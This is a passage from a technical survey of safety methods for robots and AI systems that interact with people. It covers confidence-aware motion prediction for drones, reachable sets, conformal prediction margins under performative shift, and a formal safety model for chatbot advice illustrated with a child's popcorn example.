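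$$0.9 \times 0.0067 + 0.1 \times 0.475 \approx 0.054.$$

The person then does the surprising thing. The probability of $\beta = 5$ falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0067}{0.054} \approx 0.11,$$

and the forecast chance of another surprise becomes

$$0.11 \times 0.0067 + 0.89 \times 0.475 \approx 0.42.$$

A single action has raised it from about 5% to 42%. Confidence returns more slowly than it falls, which is sensible for a safety system. The surprise divided the odds on $\beta = 5$ by 71, while each expected action multiplies them by only 1.9, so the person has to behave as expected seven times before the probability of $\beta = 5$ is back at 0.9.

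A long stretch of ordinary walking could make the predictor much less responsive to surprises. If the probability of $\beta = 5$ had climbed to 0.9999, the same surprise would raise the chance of another one only from 0.7% to 1.0%. The probability of $\beta = 5$ would fall below a half only after three surprises in a row. Fisac and colleagues guard against this by letting the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. The rate of drift therefore affects safety, because it helps determine how quickly the predictor loses confidence when a walker surprises it.

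### From the forecast to a flight path

To predict further ahead, the predictor applies the same formula from every place the person might have reached and averages over the values of $\beta$. This gives a probability map for each future moment. The probabilities form a narrow streak leading to the goal if $\beta$ is probably high, and spread out in all directions if it is probably low.

The planner also has to allow for the drone's own errors. It treats the drone as a point that can change speed instantly, but a real drone has inertia, and air currents push it around. A method called FaSTrack calculates in advance how far the drone could stray from its plan under the worst disturbance the designers allow for. This gives a tracking-error bound, a box around each planned position that the drone is guaranteed to stay inside as long as the designers' assumptions hold. The planner adds up the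 forecast probability that the person will be close enough to collide with a drone anywhere in that box, and rejects the position if the total is more than 1%.

When the forecast widens, more positions fail this check and the drone keeps further away. But the 1% limit applies to each moment separately. A plan with ten moments of 1% risk each could have a total risk anywhere from 1% to 10%, depending on how much the risks overlap. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to make up for it.

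### Forty-eight recorded walks

For the main test, 16 people each walked through three set-ups while motion-capture cameras recorded them. The team then replayed the 48 recordings while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own goal. They compared the predictor that updates $\beta$ with two that keep it fixed, one overconfident ($\beta = 10$) and one with almost no confidence ($\beta = 0.05$).

| Set-up | Closest distance to the walker | Flight time |
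|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Detour around a coffee spill that the model left out | Greatest with updating | Shortest with updating |
| Walk to two known goals, then to an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with updating |

Updating its confidence made the drone safer in only one of the three set-ups. With unknown goals, the measured benefit was speed, though Fisac and colleagues conclude that updating makes those flights safer too. The test is also too small for the calibration check that *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends. Even with no collisions in 48 walks, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate would be about 6%, which is too high to confirm the 1% limit.

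Surprisingly, the drone with almost no confidence flew closer to people at the coffee spill than the one that updated its confidence. A likely reason is that a low $\beta$ describes someone who picks a new direction at random at every step and so makes little progress. Even a very wide forecast can therefore miss a person who is walking steadily towards a destination. Suppose that a person moves at 1 m/s and chooses a new direction every half second. The chance that they will be inside a half-metre square 2 m straight ahead after 2 s is only about 0.1%, well under the planner's limit, although someone walking steadily that way is certain to be there. The calculated chance passes 1% only when the walker is about a second away.

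The test was closed-loop, but the recorded walkers couldn't respond to the drone. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration that didn't compare the three predictors.

### Everywhere a person could go

A planner can avoid probabilities by using a full reachable set, which contains every position a person could physically reach. The workshop slides *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Bajcsy, 2019) draw this set for a walker as a disc whose radius is walking speed multiplied by time. The set remains correct if the person turns unexpectedly, but not if they start running. At 1 m/s, the disc covers 12.6 m² after 2 s. The quadcopter's flying area was a 3.66 m square, or 13.4 m², so a person in the middle could reach nearly all of it in that time, and a drone that had to stay outside the set would have almost nowhere to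 fly.

Empirical reachable sets are smaller because they come from recorded behaviour. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues collected 1,000 lane changes by ten people in a driving simulator. Their algorithm first classifies the driver's behaviour, such as keeping to the lane or changing lanes. It then finds the smallest area that contains a chosen share of the recorded paths for that behaviour. The team tested the sets on paths held back for validation and compared the sets' size with that of a generic reachable set for a car at constant speed.

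| Share of recorded paths kept | Test paths inside the set, lane keeping | Test paths inside the set, lane changing | How much smaller than the generic set, lane changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 84% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
| 80% | 63% | 66% | 51% |

Sets designed to contain 90% of paths held only about 70% of the test paths. Even when the algorithm discarded nothing, 16% of the lane changes went outside the set, and the set was hardly smaller than the generic one. Conformal prediction, a statistical way of sizing such margins, is meant to prevent these shortfalls. The algorithm also shrinks the set most when it discards the paths with the most extreme steering. Those paths may be rare, but sudden swerves are among the movements a planner most needs to allow for.

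*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes sets of positions that another vehicle might occupy, which adapt to its behaviour as it drives. These sets were much smaller than worst-case sets. When the vehicle changed manoeuvre during a left turn, the sets remained accurate for the next few steps but no longer matched its path at later moments.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a compromise predictor that uses probabilities only to rule out very unlikely actions, then treats the rest as equally possible. In the paper's example, the model included two goals, but the person walked straight between them. An ordinary Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the middle, and the simulated robot collided with the person. The compromise predictor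 still treated the middle as possible, and the robot went around. The Bayesian predictor updated its estimate of the goal but had no equivalent of $\beta$, so the collision doesn't show that the quadcopter's method would have failed.

The compromise still requires designers to choose a threshold for "very unlikely", and too high a threshold makes the set too optimistic. Bajcsy and Fisac, who both worked on the quadcopter, wrote in 2024 that the right degree of pessimism was still an open challenge.

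### When the surprise comes too late

The quadcopter's forecast widens only after the person has done something unexpected. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly the quadcopter can move away. Its planner limits it to 0.25 m/s, while the person walks at about 1 m/s. Someone a metre away who turns towards the quadcopter will reach it in about a second, and it can move at most 25 cm in that time. That may be enough if the quadcopter is very small and immediately moves in the right direction.

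Unlike the drone, the automated car in the earlier example detects the surprise too late to avoid a crash, when the driver creeping into the lane 45 m ahead stops. Updating $\beta$ would prevent that crash only if something earlier, such as unusually slow creeping, had lowered the predictor's confidence.

Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, measured how much it helps to detect a change in behaviour. They simulated two robot arms at a shared workspace, one of which changed its behaviour partway through, for example from helping the other arm to blocking it. Detecting the switch cut collisions after it from 2.34 to 1.11 per run, counting any approach within 10 cm as a collision. The share of switches caught within 150 ms ranged from 30% to 86% across detectors, but collisions varied much less, from 0.99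 to 1.29 per run. In this task, at least, faster detection did little to reduce the remaining collisions. No people took part, and a human partner might change behaviour more gradually, which would be harder to detect.

Recovering confidence also takes time. Bansal and colleagues considered a predictor that initially assigns a 90% probability to a person moving at random, when the person is actually walking more or less straight. They calculated that it takes between 3.2 s and 11.2 s to assign a 90% probability to walking straight. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the person covers between 4 m and 16 m in that time and may well have left the room.

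### What caused the surprise

A surprising step lowers $\beta$ whatever the reason. The project's web page, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence Based Human Predictions*, gives the example of a bee entering the room. A person dodging a bee may jump in any direction, so an evenly spread forecast fits them fairly well. Someone avoiding spilt coffee will probably return to their original path, and someone with an unlisted goal will keep walking steadily towards it. An evenly spread forecast fits both of these walkers poorly, because it covers many places they won't go and may give too little probability to the place they will.

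The predictor can update its estimates of the goal and $\beta$ together, which helps if the true goal is on its list. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) tracks the probability that the person isn't concerned about danger, which is one possible cause of surprising behavior. This gives the planner more information than a general loss of confidence does, but only about a cause the designers anticipated.

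The drone may also cause the walker's surprising movement. Fisac and colleagues assume that the walker doesn't react to the drone, and argue that people who do react will tend to avoid a collision, which can only help. That is usually true, but two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step the same way. If a walker swerves because of the drone, the forecast widens and the drone changes course, which gives the walker something new to react to. The predictor can't represent this loop because its forecast leaves out the drone.

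### Several people at once

Forecasting people jointly quickly becomes impractical. Bajcsy's slides start from 1,000 possible positions for one person, which become a million combinations for two people and a trillion for four. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, therefore forecast each person separately. If $P_i$ is the chance of colliding with person $i$, the planner uses

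$$P_{\text{any}} \approx 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - P_i).$$

Forecasting each person separately leaves out how people react to each other, and the team relied on $\beta$ to make up for this. In a demonstration with two drones and two people, the forecasts widened as the people stepped around each other, and one drone waited until they had passed. In a simulation with ten pedestrians, each forecast took about 0.15 s. Computing all ten one after another would take 1.5 s, and a person walks about 2 m in that time, so the computer would have to run them in parallel.

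The formula also shows how a crowd can make the quadcopter freeze. If ten people each have a 0.5% chance of being in its way, the combined risk is 4.9%, nearly five times the quadcopter's limit.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, reduced the computing time by running the simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. Their predictor simulates 8,192 possible futures for each person, each with its own goal and $\beta$, and takes 8 ms per person. Lu and colleagues report that this is 300 times faster than running on an ordinary processor, but that comparison uses uncompiled code. The gain is about 29 times over compiled code on the same ordinary processor, which is still enough to make the method practical. They tested it on a wheeled robot moving at up to 1.1 m/s among as many as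 five people.

Even with faster forecasts, the robot was too cautious, because around several people the forecasts covered most of the free floor. The team then ruled out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This gave the robot more space, but it assumes that a standing person won't suddenly set off, which is the sort of surprise the method is supposed to handle.

Lu and colleagues also observed near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not matching the model. They don't report how many there were. The planner's settings may have contributed, since it penalised a position only when the chance of a collision reached 10%, ten times the quadcopter's limit. When one of the two planners they tried couldn't find a collision-free path within 0.1 s, the robot kept to its previous path. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends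 a defined fallback for this situation. For a slow robot among pedestrians, stopping would usually be better than keeping to the previous path.

Too much caution can also keep a robot from finishing its task. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares ways of controlling a robot arm near a vase. A method that treated every unfamiliar situation as unsafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often stalled before finishing. Another method, which used observations to estimate how wrong its model was, could move the arm away from the vase and then continue the task.

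### Keeping the forecast out of the safety check

Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues (2025), in *HumanHalo*, give the forecast a smaller role. Their drone flies close to people, for example to stay in front of someone as they move. A learned model forecasts the person's movements, but the drone uses this only to do its task well. The safety check starts from the current position of the person's body and computes everywhere the body could get to, and everywhere the drone could get to, at each moment in the planning period. If $u_0$ is the drone's next command, the check requires

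$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{drone}}_k(u_0) \not\subseteq \mathcal{R}^{\text{person}}_k$$

at every future step $k$. In other words, the drone must always have somewhere to go that the person can't reach by then. The two sets may overlap, which leaves the drone far more room than if it had to avoid the person's whole set. The check works much like a safety filter, a monitor that blocks an action unless a safe fallback would remain.

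With this design, a wrong forecast should leave the drone badly placed for its task but shouldn't cause a collision. The drone can also become careful before a walker surprises it. Schaefer and colleagues report that the drone avoided collisions even when its forecasts were imperfect.

The guarantee holds only if people stay within set limits on speed and acceleration, the drone moves exactly as its model predicts, and the measured positions contain no errors. The look-ahead also checks each person separately, so it wouldn't catch a case where a drone between two people could avoid either one alone but not both at once.

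*HumanFlow* (2026) criticises the assumption that the drone knows the person's position perfectly. Its drone feeds a learned forecast directly into the controller and is designed to work with an incomplete view of people, but its path then depends again on how good the forecast is. A simpler fix would keep the check from *HumanHalo* and enlarge the person's reachable set by the largest error the cameras are likely to make. If the cameras can be wrong by 20 cm, the drone stays an extra 20 cm away on every side of the person.

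## Statistical safety margins when people react to the machine

An extra 20 cm of clearance around a person is enough only if the prediction error stays below 20 cm. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the size of a predictor's past errors to set the margin around its next forecast. It works with any predictor, however crude, but it assumes that people will keep behaving as they did when engineers recorded the errors. Once a machine starts using the margin, it moves differently, and people may then behave differently too.

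### From past errors to a radius

Suppose a predictor forecasts where each of 99 pedestrians will be in two seconds, and engineers then measure how far off each forecast was. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 0.6 m. They draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast. The next pedestrian has a 90% chance of being inside the circle.

The reason is a simple count. The next pedestrian's error joins the other 99 to make 100. If nothing sets this pedestrian apart, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in order of size, so there is a 90% chance that it lands in the first 90. In general, with $k$ past errors and an allowed miss rate $\delta$, the radius is the $p$th smallest error, where

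$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, give a short proof.

A poor predictor makes large errors, so it gets a large circle, but the circle still holds 90% of people. The engineers have to measure the errors on calibration cases, which they did not use to train the predictor. The empirical reachable sets for simulated lane changes probably missed so many new paths because the algorithm fitted each set to the same paths it counted.

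### Planning around the circles

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built these circles into a robot's planner. If $x_\tau$ is the robot's planned position at a future step $\tau$ and $\hat{Y}_\tau$ is the person's forecast position, the plan must satisfy

$$\lVert x_\tau - \hat{Y}_\tau \rVert \ge d + C_\tau,$$

where $d$ is the required safety distance and $C_\tau$ is the conformal radius for that step. As long as the person is within $C_\tau$ of the forecast, the robot is at least $d$ away from the person.

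The robot needs every circle to hold for the whole trip. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the allowed risk equally between the steps, since the chance that at least one circle fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. A risk of 5% over 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each, so

$$p = \lceil (k+1) \times 0.9975 \rceil.$$

With 398 calibration cases, this gives the 399th smallest error, which doesn't exist. The planner needs at least 399 cases, and with exactly 399 the radius is the largest error.

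In a test with 2,000 calibration cases, all 20 circles held in 498 of 500 new cases, well above the guaranteed 95%. Splitting the risk across the steps makes the circles wider than necessary, because a forecast that is wrong at one step is usually wrong at the next, so the failures overlap. Calibrating on only the largest error in each run needs fewer runs, and 19 are enough for a 5% miss rate. However, a single radius for every step will be too wide for the near future unless engineers first divide each error by a typical error for its step.

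The guarantee also requires the planner to find a path at every step. In a simulation of a car at a junction with four pedestrians, the team let the planner violate the margins when it could find no path that respected them. They also had too few calibration cases to size the circles for all 60 steps of each run, so they sized them for 30. By the same calculation as before, the risk over the full run could have been 10%. The car broke its safety distance in one of 100 runs.

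### How the margin undermines itself

The count of 100 places works only if the cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the new case in among the old ones changes no probabilities. Independent recordings of the same behaviour meet this condition. If the recordings show people crossing in front of a slow car, and the car accelerates in the new case, the new case is not exchangeable with them.

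Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't change how people move. They argue that this is roughly true of a car that drives cautiously. The assumption can fail when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian, as they acknowledge, and the safety margin matters most in those cases.

Adding the margin can itself break the assumption. Suppose a car has been driving without margins, and engineers calculate a radius of 0.6 m from the recorded errors. With the margin, the car waits where it used to go and passes people at a greater distance. Pedestrians who used to stop for it may now walk on. The predictor's errors change, so 0.6 m is the right radius only for the way the car used to drive. If the engineers recalculate the radius, the car's driving changes again.

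### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this self-induced distribution shift a general mathematical form. Its opening example is a bank that predicts a customer is at high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data that people produce once the model is in use. Retraining chooses the settings that would have worked best on the data produced under the previous model:

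$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)} \, \ell(Z; \theta),$$

where $\ell$ measures the forecast error on a case $Z$. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back.

One of their examples, with numbers and drivers added, shows how this can go well. Suppose that drivers yield with probability $0.6 + 0.2f$, where $f$ is the forecast probability that they will yield. Drivers respond to the forecast because the car drives according to it. If the first forecast is 50%, drivers yield 70% of the time. Retraining moves the forecast to 70%, and drivers then yield 74% of the time. The next forecasts are 74% and 74.8%, and they approach 75%, at which point the forecast matches how often drivers yield.

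The stable forecast is calibrated, but a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, because drivers then yield 77% of the time and so become more predictable. A company that picked the model with the lowest error in use would end up with an overconfident one.

Retraining is certain to settle if people's behaviour changes only a little when the model changes a little. Perdomo and colleagues express this as

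$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert,$$

where $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average movement that turns one distribution into the other. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, where $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error function can change and $\gamma$ is its minimum curvature. Retraining converges if this factor is below 1. In the example with the drivers, it is 0.2.

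Abrupt reactions can prevent retraining from converging. Suppose the car pushes in whenever it forecasts at least a 50% chance that drivers will make room, and they respond by closing the gap. When the forecast is lower, the car hangs back and they make room. No stable model exists in this case, so retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 100% and 0%.

Recent work avoids this problem by using a weaker definition of stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a stability result that holds however people respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes stable mixtures, in which the operator picks a model at random for each prediction. In the merging example, the operator could choose at random between forecasts of 50% and 49.9%. Drivers would close the gap half the time, and no single forecast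 would have done noticeably better on the combined data. But the planner can't use such a forecast to tell what the next driver will do, so a stable mixture can be useless for safety.

The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same behaviour in people. This assumption fails when people keep learning after the machine has stopped changing, as the drivers did in simulation when they gradually learned to get past a fixed planner.

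### Recalibrating round after round

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply the idea of a stable point to conformal margins. Their algorithm looks for a margin that stays correct after other road users have reacted to it:

1. Drive with the current margins, starting from zero, and record $K$ runs.
2. For each number of steps ahead, find the largest forecast error in every run. Take the $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$th smallest of these as the new radius, $\hat{q}_{r+1}$.
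3. Move the margin most of the way to the new radius: $q_{r+1} = (1-w)\,q_r + w\,\hat{q}_{r+1}$, with $w$ between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until the change falls below a chosen threshold.

The smoothing in step 3 limits how much the machine's behaviour, and therefore everyone else's, changes in one round. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the same trade-off for retraining: changing the model too eagerly can cause shifts that hinder convergence, but the model can't reach the stable point if it never changes.

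Convergence depends on two numbers. $L_{CP}$ is the most that the radius can change for each unit of change in behaviour, and $L_{MPC}$ is the most that behaviour can change for each unit of change in the radius. If

$$L_{MPC} \times L_{CP} < 1,$$

each full update brings the distribution of behaviour closer to a single fixed point. With a product of 0.5, for example, the remaining distance halves every round. At the fixed point, the margins have the promised coverage. Before it, the theorem promises only progress towards it.

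Both conditions are doubtful for real traffic. Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{CP}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but it can be far larger when people fall into distinct groups. Suppose 89% of drivers yield, with forecast errors of 0.2 m, and 11% refuse, with errors of 3 m. The 90% radius is then 3 m. If the share who refuse drops to 9%, the radius falls to 0.2 m. Two drivers in 100 switching from refusing to yielding moves the average path by about 6 cm but shrinks the radius by 2.8 m, about 50 times as much. With the smaller margin, the car might drive closer and provoke more refusals, which would push the radius back up to 3 m.

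Their argument for a finite $L_{MPC}$ is that a planner's solution changes smoothly if its constraints do. This accounts for the machine's reaction but not the other driver's. The argument can fail even for the machine, because a slightly wider margin may make a planner switch from passing on the left to passing on the right.

### What happened in the simulations

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles crossing a circle to reach their goals. With two vehicles, only one used margins, and the allowed miss rate was 15%. With three vehicles, all used margins, and the allowed miss rate was 10%. The iterative methods used 250 calibration runs in each of four rounds, and the one-off method used all 1,000 runs at once. One version also retrained the predictor in every round.

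| Method | Two vehicles: outside the region | Collisions | Reached goal safely | Three vehicles: outside the region | Collisions | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margins | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Margins calculated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

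Safety margins calculated only once were much too wide with two vehicles and much too narrow with three. With two, the cautious vehicle kept its distance, so the other hardly had to swerve and probably became easier to forecast. The three vehicles were all cautious and took detours that were rare in the predictor's data. Even an engineer who knows that people will react therefore can't assume that the old margin is wide enough.

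The benefits of recalibration are less clear. With two vehicles, the one-off margins caused no collisions in 200 test runs, and recalibration mainly helped the vehicles avoid deadlocks. With three vehicles, recalibration alone slightly missed its 10% target and got fewer vehicles safely to their goals than the one-off margins did. Retraining the predictor as well produced the large improvement.

The results for each round show what people would have been exposed to along the way.

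| Round | Two vehicles, recalibrated: outside the region | Collisions | Three vehicles, recalibrated and retrained: outside the region | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0% | 71.3% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 6.5% | 26.8% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 2.5% | 12.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

In the first round with three vehicles, the regions missed 71% of the time, when the target was 10%. With two vehicles, collisions rose from none to 6.5% in the second round, after the method had used the first round's good results to shrink the margins. Before the first round, the algorithm has to collect data with no margins, which led to a collision in about two runs out of five. No company could do that on a street, though it is acceptable in a simulator.

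The margins may not have settled, either. When Binny and Dixit kept recalibrating the three vehicles past the stopping point without retraining the predictor, the margins began to change again, and they swung more widely with less smoothing. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence of stability. The paper also gives two versions of the stopping rule, one comparing the old margin with the newly calculated radius and the other comparing it with the smoothed margin. The second is risky because heavy smoothing makes every change look small. If $w = 0.2$, a margin that is still 0.5 from its target moves by only 0.1.

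All the other road users in these tests ran planning software much like the machine's own, so the results don't show how quickly human drivers would adapt, or whether their behavior would settle at all.

### Keeping the guarantee in every round

A safer way to recalibrate is to start with a margin that is too wide and shrink it only as far as the evidence allows. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this by adding an allowance for people's reactions before the machine changes its behaviour. If $q_j$ is the radius calculated from round $j$, the next round uses

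$$r_{j+1} = q_j + M_{j+1},$$

where $M_{j+1}$ is the most that the coming change of plan could add to the forecast error.

The new plan depends on the new radius, and $M_{j+1}$ depends on the new plan. The team breaks the circle with a number $\kappa$, which limits how much the forecast error can change for each metre of change in the radius. When the data support a smaller radius and $\kappa$ is below 1, the smallest safe choice is

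$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1 + \kappa}.$$

In a simulation with six drones, the starting radius was 8 m, the first round of data gave a radius of 1.31 m, and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 \approx 3.8$ m. The radius fell to about 1 m by the fifth round, and the regions kept at least the guaranteed 90% coverage throughout.

The second test simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, with a predictor deliberately designed to ignore this reaction. Recalibrating without the allowance made coverage drop to nearly zero in the early rounds. Coverage also collapsed when the margins were calculated only once. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the 90% target while the radius shrank.

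*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this approach to teams of machines and makes the same distinction between eventually reaching a fixed point and having coverage after every update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar allowance for controllers that keep adjusting to what they measure.

This stronger guarantee requires designers to know in advance how strongly people can react and to start with a radius that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges if $\kappa$ is below one third. Their drone example converged with $\kappa = 0.6$, so convergence is also possible outside the range the theorem covers.

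A finite limit may not exist for people who make yes-or-no decisions. If a pedestrian crosses whenever the gap in traffic is longer than 4 s, a car that slows slightly can lengthen a 3.9 s gap to 4.1 s and change the pedestrian's path by several metres. Even for smooth reactions, the limit can grow quickly with time. If each step can enlarge a difference in someone's position by 5%, 50 steps can enlarge it more than elevenfold. The method can use an estimate from data in place of the worst-case limit, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate's accuracy.

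Huang and colleagues run the early rounds in a simulator before the robot moves, so that no one is exposed to them. The robot makes a plan, simulates how the crowd would react, recalculates the radius and plans again. It acts once the plan and radius settle or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The margin is then valid for the simulated crowd, but it holds for the real crowd only if real people react the same way.

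### Changes that the machine didn't cause

Behaviour around a machine also changes for outside reasons, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle this by choosing margins to suit the measured conditions. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to produce typical forecast errors for a given condition. The planner measures the condition, generates 500 to 1,000 artificial errors and calculates a conformal radius from them.

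The artificial errors won't match the real ones exactly, so the method adds a further margin using robust conformal prediction, which protects against any change in the errors up to a chosen size. Roughly, if every error could grow by up to 20 cm, the radius needs an extra 20 cm. If up to 3% of cases could change in any way, a 90% guarantee needs about the 93rd percentile of the errors instead of the 90th.

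The team tested the method in ten simulated two-lane environments, five of which the diffusion model had never seen. The simulated car estimated the conditions from the other vehicles' sideways speed. The robust margins kept the 90% coverage in all ten environments. Fixed margins from the original environment often failed when the car couldn't replan, and artificial errors without the extra margin also led to some violations. Replanning prevented many of the collisions even when coverage was poor. Generating the errors and planning took up to half a second, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough, although that is four of the simulation's time steps.

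This approach suits changes that are visible before the machine acts. It can't handle reactions to the machine's next move this way, because the relevant condition is then the plan, which the planner hasn't chosen yet. Rahaman and colleagues leave such reactions to future work. Binny and Dixit's method can adjust to people's reactions over several rounds, but sudden fog would make its latest calibration data out of date.

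Reweighting is another way to reuse old data. If close passes made up 2% of the calibration cases but will make up 20% under a new plan, each old close pass counts ten times as much. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) examines this kind of correction for models that forecast the results of a machine's actions, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses reweighted data to choose a policy that keeps risk within a limit. But reweighting can't make up for the missing data if the old plan never produced a close pass.

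Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting the safety margin during use. Huang and colleagues object that it guarantees only the average error rate over a very long run. A robot could meet a 10% error target for the year and still make repeated errors during its first afternoon in a new building.

### An average over people

Even with exchangeable cases, 90% coverage is an average. Suppose that nine in ten pedestrians walk steadily and fall outside their circles 5% of the time, while the tenth is a running child who falls outside 55% of the time. The overall miss rate is

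$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.10,$$

so the margin meets its target and fails most of the children. A miss isn't always a collision, because the person may have moved away from the machine, but a child who runs into the road is likely to be one of the dangerous misses.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With a set of 99 errors, there is about a 6% chance that the resulting radius covers less than 85% of people. Binny and Dixit use a stricter calculation that allows for this, and a larger calibration set also makes such a shortfall less likely.

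Low miss rates require a lot of data. For a rate of one in 10,000, engineers need at least 9,999 calibration cases, even with only one score per run. If they recalibrate after each change in the machine's behaviour, they need at least that many new cases each round, collected from people who are already reacting to the latest version.

Engineers can protect children better by calibrating for them separately, if the sensors can reliably tell who is a child. Under the rule that splits a 5% risk over 20 steps, they would need at least 399 recorded cases involving children.

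## Chatbots and the reactions of their users

A system can calibrate separately for children only if it knows which users are children, and a chatbot often has only a few typed words from which to tell. A chatbot also can't prevent harm by keeping clear of a physical position, because its advice does harm only through what the user then does. A filter that checks text can therefore approve every sentence of a conversation that leads to a fire.

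### A quarter of a cup of kernels

Bajcsy and Fisac give a longer version of their example of the child and the microwave. The child says that their parents aren't home and asks how to make popcorn. The chatbot asks whether there is a microwave, then tells the child to pour a quarter cup of kernels into a bowl, cover the bowl with a plate, and heat it for four minutes. A content filter would not flag these instructions, but they are dangerous if the bowl is metal, and the chatbot never asked what the bowl was made of.

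Bajcsy and Fisac gave this conversation to GPT-4 and asked whether the user might have come to harm. It replied that the bowl might not be microwave-safe, that steam could build up under the plate and that four minutes might be too long. They present this as anecdotal evidence that language models already contain knowledge of many everyday hazards. But they asked after the event, and their question hinted at harm. A chatbot would have to make the same forecast before its first answer, without such a hint and without warning users about every recipe.

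### The game between a chatbot and its user

Their formal model has three states. The world state, $s$, includes what the bowl is made of. The human's internal state, $z^H$, covers beliefs and intentions, such as the child's belief that any bowl will do. The AI's internal state, $z^{AI}$, is its representation of the whole situation, which for a language model is the set of numbers that encodes the conversation so far. The AI has direct access only to this last state, which changes with each exchange:

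$$z^{AI}_{t+1} = f^{AI}(z^{AI}_t, a^{AI}_t, a^H_t, o^{AI}_t).$$

Here $a^{AI}$ is what the chatbot writes, $a^H$ is what the person does, and $o^{AI}$ is anything else that the AI observes.

The action bound, $\hat{A}^H(z^{AI})$, depends on the AI's current picture of the person. The failure set contains the states in which the person has suffered unacceptable harm. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the true failure set, which depends on $s$ and $z^H$, from the inferred one, $\mathcal{F}^{AI}$, which contains the states where, according to the AI's own representation, harm may have occurred. Designers can fill the inferred set with explicit rules, common sense drawn from the model, what a user reports, such as an allergy, or needs the AI infers from a user's behaviour.

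A margin, $\ell$, measures how far the situation is from failure and is negative inside the failure set. The safety value of a starting state is

$$V(z_0^{AI}) = \max_{\pi^{AI}} \min_{\pi^H} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(z_t^{AI}).$$

The AI chooses its best strategy, $\pi^{AI}$, and an imaginary adversary chooses the worst human behaviour, $\pi^H$, that the bound allows. The value is the smallest margin that ever occurs. If this value is zero or more, the AI can keep the person safe whatever they do within the bound.

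The popcorn conversation shows how much the value depends on the bound. Let the margin be −1 if a metal bowl is in a running microwave and 1 otherwise, and suppose the chatbot has just written "take a bowl". If the bound allows the child to do only what the chatbot has told them to do, the value is 1, because the chatbot can still ask about the bowl before it mentions the microwave. If the child might run ahead and start the microwave, the value is −1, and the chatbot needed to write "microwave-safe" in its first instruction. If the child might ignore that instruction too, the value was −1 before the conversation began, and no wording can guarantee safety.

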